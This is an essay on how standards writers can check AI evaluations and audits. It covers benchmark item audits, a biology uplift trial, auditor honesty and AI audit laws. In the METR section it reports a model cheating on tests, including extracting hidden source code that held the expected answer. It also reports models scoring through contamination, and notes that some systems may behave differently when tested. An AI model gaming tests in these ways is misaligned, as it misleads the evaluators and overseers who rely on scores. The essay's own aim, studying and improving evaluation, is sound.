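Standards writers can use an interlaboratory study to learn whether two laboratories that follow a measurement standard will get the same answer. An organiser sends samples of the same material to several laboratories, and each laboratory measures them several times by the written method. The method has good repeatability if the results within each laboratory are close together, and good reproducibility if the results from different laboratories are also close.

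ISO 5725, the ISO standard for these studies, separates the two with a simple sum:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r².

Here s_r is the spread of repeated results within a laboratory, s_L is the spread between laboratories, and s_R is the total spread to expect when different laboratories test the same thing. If s_r is 1 unit and s_L is 3, then s_R is √10, or about 3.2 units. A laboratory that repeats the test a hundred times will almost eliminate the effect of its own scatter, but its average may still differ from another laboratory's by 3 units or more.

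When several laboratories run the same test, a committee can work out what to repair in the standard by separating the variation within laboratories from the variation between them. If results vary within laboratories, the committee can require more repetitions. If they vary between laboratories, the text probably leaves something unspecified, such as the room temperature or how to cut the sample, and the committee has to find out what. A handful of laboratories can do such a study before publication, years before a scheduled review would bring in complaints.

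AI evaluation scores can vary both within one laboratory and between laboratories. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same laboratory can ask the same questions twice and get different scores. Two laboratories may also word the instructions differently, allow a different number of attempts, stop the model after a different amount of text, or use different graders. Any of these choices can change a score, and many published test methods do not specify some of them.

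An international network of government institutes for AI safety and security ran joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the July exercise, participants from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and whether they can carry out cyberattacks. The participants focused more on problems with the test methods than on how well each model did, which is the right priority while the methods are this immature.

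Standards writers learn most from a joint exercise when it changes one thing at a time. If one institute tests a model in Korean and another tests it in French, a gap between their scores could come from the language or the institute. At least two institutes have to run the same test in the same language to separate these causes.

Disagreement between laboratories matters most where a score has consequences. If a standard requires extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70, and one laboratory scores a model at 68 while another scores it at 73, the developer has an incentive to use the first laboratory. The standard's writers need an interlaboratory study either to specify the test settings more tightly or to set the limit low enough to allow for the known disagreement.

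### Do written tests predict help in a laboratory?

Laboratories can agree perfectly on a score that is a poor measure of what people care about. Language models now score higher than experts on written tests of laboratory biology, including questions about planning experiments and working out why they failed. Developers and governments worry that such a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Anyone who bases a safety threshold on a written test assumes that a model with a high score would actually help someone do the laboratory work.

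Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this assumption with a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, without a teacher or written procedure, on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

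Before the trial began, the researchers chose the number of people who completed the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They badly underestimated how hard the tasks were, and a committee of experts setting a threshold by judgement might well have done the same. But the forecast may have been right about how much AI helps. It implied that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial had too few successes, nine in total, to rule that out.

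People with AI did better on other measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. I think the models probably helped a little.

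Records of what participants did suggest why the written tests predicted a larger benefit. Experts write the test questions in technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

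A threshold based only on written tests will probably be triggered too early for beginners. It may be about right for trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so a threshold should specify whose abilities it covers. Written tests are still useful because a laboratory can run one on every new model, whereas this trial took two months of bench work and the results came out six months later. It makes sense to use written tests routinely and run a trial now and then to check what a given score means in practice. So far, this trial is one such check. Another with newer models would show whether people do better in the laboratory as the scores rise.

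A committee would be unwise to relax a threshold because of this result. Developers have since replaced the models used in the trial, and people are getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Their trial was also too small. They had planned for 18.8% of people to succeed without AI, and at the actual rate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A committee worried about a rare catastrophe should look at the top of the plausible range, where AI makes success at a task 2.6 times as likely.

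The trial also tested the assumption behind a threshold, but not the safeguards that the threshold triggers. A third group, using the same models with the safety classifiers switched on, would have shown whether the classifiers remove the help that the models give. The researchers would have needed many more participants or easier tasks to get a clear answer.

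## Checking AI tests for faulty questions and misleading scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. It acts as a standard once developers or regulators rely on its score, even if no committee approved it. OpenAI, for example, tracks coding benchmarks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about releasing risky models. If these benchmarks are faulty, those decisions may be wrong.

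The biology trial tested whether AI models that score high on written questions also help people with laboratory work. It is easier to check whether the questions are sound and the scoring accepts correct answers. Benchmark writers can do this with an item audit, in which reviewers look for faults in individual tasks. In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks found faults in at least 16%, about 30% and 42% of their tasks.

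### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. It uses fault reports from 12 open-source projects and the repairs that the projects' programmers made. The model gets a report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while the second checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

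The tests also come from the projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular repair, so they can fail a different repair that works just as well. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon began reporting scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

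Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. A task counted as faulty if its tests or description made it extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

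The reviewers found 82 such tasks, or 59.4% of the 138. In 49 of them, the tests required a detail that the description did not. For example, the tests for a tool that draws diagrams of code check for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a solution that works but uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, a project's programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

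The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. As a share of the whole benchmark,

82 / 500 = 16.4%,

so at least 16% of the tasks are faulty. The audit did not cover the other 362. They probably contain fewer faults of this kind, because a task whose tests fail correct repairs is likely to end up among those that models get wrong. But the opposite fault would be concentrated there. If a task's tests are so lenient that a half-finished repair passes, models will appear to solve it, and an auditor who starts from failures will never look at it. The audit therefore sets a minimum for the faults that lower scores and reveals almost nothing about lenient tests, which raise them.

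OpenAI also found that contamination had inflated scores. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests check for a setting called "edit_only" that the description does not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

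OpenAI looked for contamination in three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Because OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, nobody can use the result to correct old scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

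### Faults in the replacement

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, had built SWE-bench Pro with longer and more realistic tasks. As developers moved to it, others did too. CAIS, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the scores on its public dashboard to "ground AI safety discussions". OpenAI had checked the new benchmark for contamination and found less than in SWE-bench Verified, but it had not yet audited the tasks as it had for the older benchmark.

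OpenAI did so a few months later and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first checked the 731 public tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

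The second audit also looked for lenient tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The engineers had to form a view of each task before reading the filter's analysis, which made them less likely to simply agree with it.

But both groups reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, so the number of broken tasks it missed is unknown. OpenAI could estimate it by asking the engineers to review a random sample of the other 445 tasks. If they reviewed 50 and found five broken, that would suggest about 45 more broken tasks, and the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to about 40%. If OpenAI mixed the sample with flagged tasks and didn't tell the engineers which were which, it would also learn how readily they call a task broken.

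By the engineers' figures, 24.7% of tasks have faults other than lenient tests, and these faults should mostly count against the model. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most 75.3%, but the best score was 80.3%. That model must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps by guessing what the tests required, or by remembering or finding the original repair. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Removing the broken tasks from the total would not fix such scores, because models can also copy answers to sound tasks.

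### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, avoids some of these problems. Mathematicians wrote the questions for it, other experts vetted them, and Epoch AI keeps all but a few private. Each question has a definite answer that a program can check. Yet in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the questions.

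A thorough human review was planned, and the final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 questions that the institute corrected and 12 that it removed in June 2026, or 147 of the original 350 (42%). Errors were about as common in the hardest group of questions (19 of 50) as in the rest (128 of 300).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reviewed closely | Faulty | Share of all tasks |
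|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200–249 | 27–34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | Whole benchmark under review | 147 | 42% |

The auditors searched in different ways and counted different things as faults, so these shares do not show that FrontierMath was the worst of the three. Epoch AI repaired most of its faulty questions, whereas OpenAI urged developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and to examine results on SWE-bench Pro carefully. Repairing a useful test lets people keep using it, but scores on the old and new versions cannot be compared unless somebody reruns the older models on the new version.

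Keeping questions private protects them from contamination, but it also keeps out people who might notice errors. Anyone could inspect the public tasks of SWE-bench, while most of FrontierMath's questions were visible only to Epoch AI and the few people it trusted. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. NIST accepted the same trade-off. A benchmark's owner can reduce the problem by letting outside reviewers examine the questions in confidence and by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

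Expert vetting before publication is not enough, since both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified had it. This also matters for a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026. Scale developed it with CAISSI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, which was called CAISI until recently. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected the 600 questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The best models answered about 67% correctly. Until someone audits the questions that models get wrong, and a sample of those they get right, it will be hard to tell how much of the remaining third reflects the limits of the models rather than faulty questions.

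OpenAI and Epoch AI both used AI to find suspect questions, which makes audits much cheaper than they were a few years ago. But if a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote a question, it will accept the wrong answer and won't flag the question.

### How a scoring rule can decide the result

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks needs a rule for turning results into a score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses software tasks and estimates of how long each would take a skilled person. From these it calculates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

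In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules:

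| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The model's behaviour was the same in each case, but the highest value is more than 20 times the lowest. Each rule has a weakness. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, and if it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work the model never did. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a long time horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

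If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under the other two.

METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a reasonable judgement, but it depended on evidence from outside the test, which a standard based only on the time horizon would not have taken into account. METR also suspects that the instructions it gives a model affect how often the model cheats.

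Standards writers should therefore set the scoring rule before testing starts, and require evaluators to report how often the model cheated and how its score changes under other reasonable rules. If the score is above the limit under some rules and below it under others, the standard should classify the result as inconclusive and specify the next step, such as a new test with the loopholes closed.

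### What developers of safety benchmarks hear back

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it used constantly, after noticing that scores had stalled. The maker of a less prominent benchmark may never get such a warning. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built or maintained benchmarks for unsafe behaviour, such as bias, toxic language or bad advice on mental health. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. At the time, four of the participants worked in industry and one at a university.

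The benchmark creators hoped that others would use their benchmarks to compare models or hold developers to account, but they were unsure whether anyone did. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference. "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used," he said. He had planned to keep improving it, but without feedback he had little reason to. Another said the new data he would need to update his benchmark was hard to get.

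Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would learn any question he made public, so he estimated an expiry date for each set of questions and planned to replace it. Other benchmark writers could easily copy this practice, which resembles the stability dates that ISO is introducing for its standards.

The participants in industry judged product safety using internal tests, records of what users had asked, complaints and other feedback, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They did not use published benchmarks for this purpose. Their methods let them adapt quickly to new problems, but companies rarely share their internal tests, so outsiders can't tell whether those tests are better than the public ones or just more convenient.

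Safety benchmarks are also harder to audit than coding or mathematics benchmarks, because experts may disagree about the right answer. The participant who worked on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, despite training sessions and several rounds of marking. A disputed answer could therefore be an error or a real difference of opinion. Another participant thought benchmarks should record such differences, since a stereotype in one country may mean nothing in another. An auditor would therefore record how far the experts disagree, instead of classing every question as sound or broken.

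Five interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. Even if Li and colleagues had picked participants at random, finding that four out of five had not updated a benchmark would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%. But they recruited through professional contacts and social media, and participants may have described their own work too favourably. The interviews are therefore not enough to conclude that the AI industry in general ignores published safety benchmarks.

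The lack of feedback is still plausible, since nobody is required to tell a benchmark's maker who uses it. Li and colleagues suggest that NIST or a similar body collect this information and pass it on. That body could start with a public register where evaluators record which version of a benchmark they used, why they used it, and which questions they thought were faulty.

### Whether scores predict results in real work

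A benchmark with sound questions and a fair scoring rule can still mislead people about how a system will perform outside the test. Researchers say a test has external validity if its results carry over to real conditions, and auditing its questions can't establish that. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect real improvements in software development, but it based this conclusion on faulty tasks and contamination and didn't compare scores with actual work.

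Evaluators themselves doubt how much their tests show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, expects the problem to grow as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents, because more things can then affect the outcome. Some systems may also behave differently when tested. Yet Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers test results among the best available evidence of how safe AI systems are.

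These people know the tests well, but the biology trial is more useful than their opinions because it measured what people achieved. However, the trial covered one kind of work and one generation of models, so it can't establish how well coding or mathematics scores predict anything.

For coding, a direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several models with different benchmark scores the same list of repairs that a software project needs, have the project's programmers review the changes without knowing which model wrote them, and count how many they accept. If models with higher scores did no better, buyers and regulators should stop relying on the score. The scores would need to differ widely, since a comparison of two models that score 79% and 80% would be mostly noise. Companies that keep logs and user feedback already have much of the data for such comparisons.

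A small benchmark also gives an imprecise estimate of how well a model would do on similar questions. The hardest part of FrontierMath now has 43 questions, so a model that answers 22 correctly scores 51%. If those questions are a random sample of many similar ones, the model's accuracy on the wider group could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider group, and tries out a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Such methods help evaluators avoid overstating small differences in scores, but they can't correct for questions that are faulty or unlike real work.

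### What NIST asks of evaluators

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guideline on how to run benchmarks, for anyone who evaluates language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results.

Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, says evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then record what each benchmark measures, and whether it directly measures the ability they care about or only something related. They should guard against cheating, and think hard before giving a model access to the internet, where it may find the answers. When they report a score, they should state its uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond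 what they tested.

This advice would have prevented some of the confusion described above. For example, an evaluator would have to explain why a score on repairing open-source software should inform a decision about a model's danger. But neither NIST's announcement nor Smith's summary mentions checking the scores later against how the system performed in use. Both are short accounts of a longer draft, which may include such a check.

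NIST accepted comments until the end of March 2026 and did not plan to publish them. It appears not to have finished the guideline, AI 800-2, by July. That month, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that had run the joint testing exercises, issued its own advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the first draft.

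The network asks evaluators to inspect individual questions where they can, and to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It also asks them to record whether a benchmark measures an ability directly or predicts a later outcome. These precautions are useful before a test, but the network's advice doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so an evaluator can follow all of it without finding out whether a prediction came true.

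The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further, requiring developers who follow it to show that their model evaluations have external validity, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. In August 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a draft framework for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems. The simplest addition to AI 800-2 would be to ask evaluators to write down what a score leads them to expect in use and the date when they or the system's operator will check.

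### Auditors with a stake in the result

OpenAI audited two benchmarks on which its models compete. It had an incentive to start with the tasks its models failed, because finding faults in those tasks made the models look better. A developer could use the same method to discredit a benchmark on which a rival leads. Epoch AI also has a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its questions.

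Still, much of what OpenAI published went against its interests. It showed that its own GPT-5.2 had benefited from contamination, counted lenient tests as faults in the second audit, and retracted a recommendation it had made only months earlier. It also described several faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified in enough detail for any programmer to check them, so the evidence that those tasks are broken is strong regardless of who found them. The overall percentages are less reliable because they depend on which tasks OpenAI selected and how strictly its reviewers judged them.

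Excluding developers from this work would be a mistake. They have records of thousands of attempts by their models and can afford to have six engineers review a single task. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of at least 1,430 reviews, which few university groups could pay for.

Independent evaluators are not always free of the developer's influence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

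A benchmark's owner could use a developer's audit without trusting it. The developer would hand over its verdict on every task and the models' attempts. Reviewers with no stake in the scores would then re-examine a random sample, including tasks the developer had judged sound or never reviewed. They would need to agree on what counts as a broken task before seeing which models would gain from removing one.

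## Audits and certificates

OpenAI audited benchmarks used to compare its own models with competitors' models. Companies that have to show they meet a standard are often in a similar position, because they usually choose and pay their auditor.

In an audit, an auditor checks an organisation or system against criteria taken from a standard, using records, staff interviews and measurements. If the evidence falls short of the criteria, the auditor records a finding, and the organisation has to correct the fault. For example, if a standard requires a company to test its fire alarms every month, the auditor checks a few months of the log to see whether somebody ran the test. A missing month is a finding, and the company might correct it by giving one person the job.

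A clean audit shows compliance, at least in the parts the auditor examined, but not that the requirement works, because the auditor takes the requirement as given. A committee that hears of 500 clean audits therefore can't tell whether the requirement works, whether it is so easy that everyone meets it, or whether the auditors were lenient.

### Who receives the findings

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate for an ISO management standard hires a private certifier. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns each year for a shorter audit. The company receives the full report and the certifier keeps a copy. An accreditation body, which checks that certifiers are competent, reads a sample of their files and watches some audits. Regulators see the findings only where a law or contract gives them access. Customers usually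 see only the certificate, which doesn't list the faults the auditor found.

The committee that wrote the standard isn't regularly part of this chain. Some auditors sit on committees and can describe what they have seen, and ISO's new rules let certifiers ask what a clause means. But a certifier with thousands of reports doesn't have to tell the committee how often companies failed each clause, so the most systematic record of how people apply a requirement mostly stays in private files.

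### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Audit files are useful to a committee only if their findings are true. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether they were in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to send the pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases.

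The court had set rules to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

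The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

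Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect a check. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for fine particles in chimney gas were above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% for the engineers.

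Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. After the researchers adjusted for which kinds of plants submitted audits, the reduction was still 19 percentage points.

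About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. At plants whose water received no further treatment, a reduction of that size in organic waste would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the limit is 30. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations and part of the estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system.

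The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which chance could explain. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit more than tenfold, compared with under 10% where it exceeded it by less than 50%. An auditor who recorded only a pass or a fail would have missed most of this improvement, so standards writers should ask for the measurements too.

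### Why the new audits were more accurate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and some would probably have failed on their own. Auditors who received more money without any checks could have taken it and kept inventing readings. If the engineers had repeated readings while plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients.

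Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement did not come from hiring better firms, or from firms having more money to spend on all their work.

Some evidence also supports two of the parts. When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. When engineers had recently checked one of a firm's old-system plants, the firm reported more accurately at its other old-system plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

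The repeat readings seem the most useful part for standards writers to copy, because they discourage false reports and show how common they are. The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues put the benefit at $7,300, though they describe both figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

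### Do certified organisations perform better?

The auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure pollution directly. An auditor who certifies a management system instead checks how a company organises its work, so somebody has to test separately whether certified companies get better results. Researchers have done this for OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard whose requirements include looking for hazards, training staff and investigating accidents. It was the basis for the newer ISO 45001.

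In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' private records with the US government's injury data. They found that certified workplaces were safer than uncertified ones, partly because the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so only the rest of the difference could be an effect of certification.

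Suppose certified factories have three injuries per 100 workers a year and uncertified ones have five. If the certified factories had four before certification and the others have stayed at five, certification can explain at most half of the gap.

BSI, the British standards body and a seller of certification, says a study of about 300 certified workplaces found that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. BSI calls the research conclusive, which is too strong because certificates were not assigned at random. A company that hires a determined new safety manager may apply for a certificate and reduce injuries in the same year, and some of that reduction would have happened without the certificate.

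Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 American manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved more than expected after certification. It is hard to see why a safety standard would increase sales so reliably, which suggests that some of these companies were becoming better managed in general. Results from elsewhere are mixed. In Iran, for example, researchers followed three certified companies and found that only one clearly became safer.

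A customer may use a certificate to find a safer supplier without caring why it is safer, but a standards committee needs to know whether its requirements made the difference. Even if certification did reduce injuries by 20%, the committee would not know which clauses helped. It could learn more by matching audit findings to injuries. If workplaces that neglected accident investigations had more injuries later, while those with untidy paperwork did not, the committee would have a reason to keep the clause on investigations and simplify the one on paperwork. Viswanathan and colleagues showed that researchers can link certifiers' records to injury data, but this analysis would also require the audit findings.

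### Who will audit AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does for AI roughly what OHSAS 18001 did for safety at work. A company that follows it sets a policy, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, assigns responsibilities and reviews how well the process works. The standard sets no limit on how often a system may fail, so a certificate shows that a company manages AI in an organised way but doesn't show that its models are safe. The research on OHSAS 18001 gives some reason to hope that such a process helps. To check, researchers would need companies to count AI failures consistently, as American employers do with injuries.

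New laws and promises add other kinds of audit:

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays the auditor | What the auditor examines | What is public | Route to standards writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | How it manages AI | The certificate | Certifiers' questions; auditors on committees |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the law; internal controls | A summary and a redacted report | None required |
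| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Presumably the client | AI systems and models | A register of auditors | State working groups on AI safety standards |
| Developers' own pledges | The developer, though some evaluators take no fee | Models and safety practices | Varies | None required |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. No other state has such an audit requirement, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

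The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict her notes. She must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

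California enacted its two laws in September 2026. SB 813, which became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, says the state will also convene working groups to help identify AI safety standards. Because the same agency oversees both, it could easily ask the verification organisations which standards they found unclear or impossible to check, and pass the answers to the working groups.

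The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling the kind of AI audit the law covers, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives her report to the client. She may not seek a job with the client during the audit, though an earlier version of the bill would also have barred her from taking one for 12 months afterwards. CIO Dive describes the two laws as parts of one framework for outside evaluation.

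### When developers write the criteria

The Illinois law mainly requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. The developer therefore writes most of the criteria for its own audit.

In 2025, AI developers' safety frameworks were often too vague to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most developers said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". If a developer briefly considers a pause and then continues, an auditor can hardly conclude that it broke this commitment.

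The researchers judged the developers' written frameworks, which may differ from their practice, and some developers have since revised theirs. Low scores are also unsurprising in such a young field. But seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, so many had not even committed to checking their own work.

A yearly audit could make the frameworks vaguer. A developer that promises a specific test and misses it will have to publish the deviation, while a rival that promised nothing specific gets a clean report. The law counters this by requiring developers to publish their reasons for any material change to the framework, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker.

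Precise standards would help more. Under the Illinois law, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If the developer adopts a precise requirement from one of these, the auditor has a criterion that the developer did not write. The requirement's writers could also learn from the published reports whether developers met it, unless the developers redact that part.

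### How independent the evaluators are

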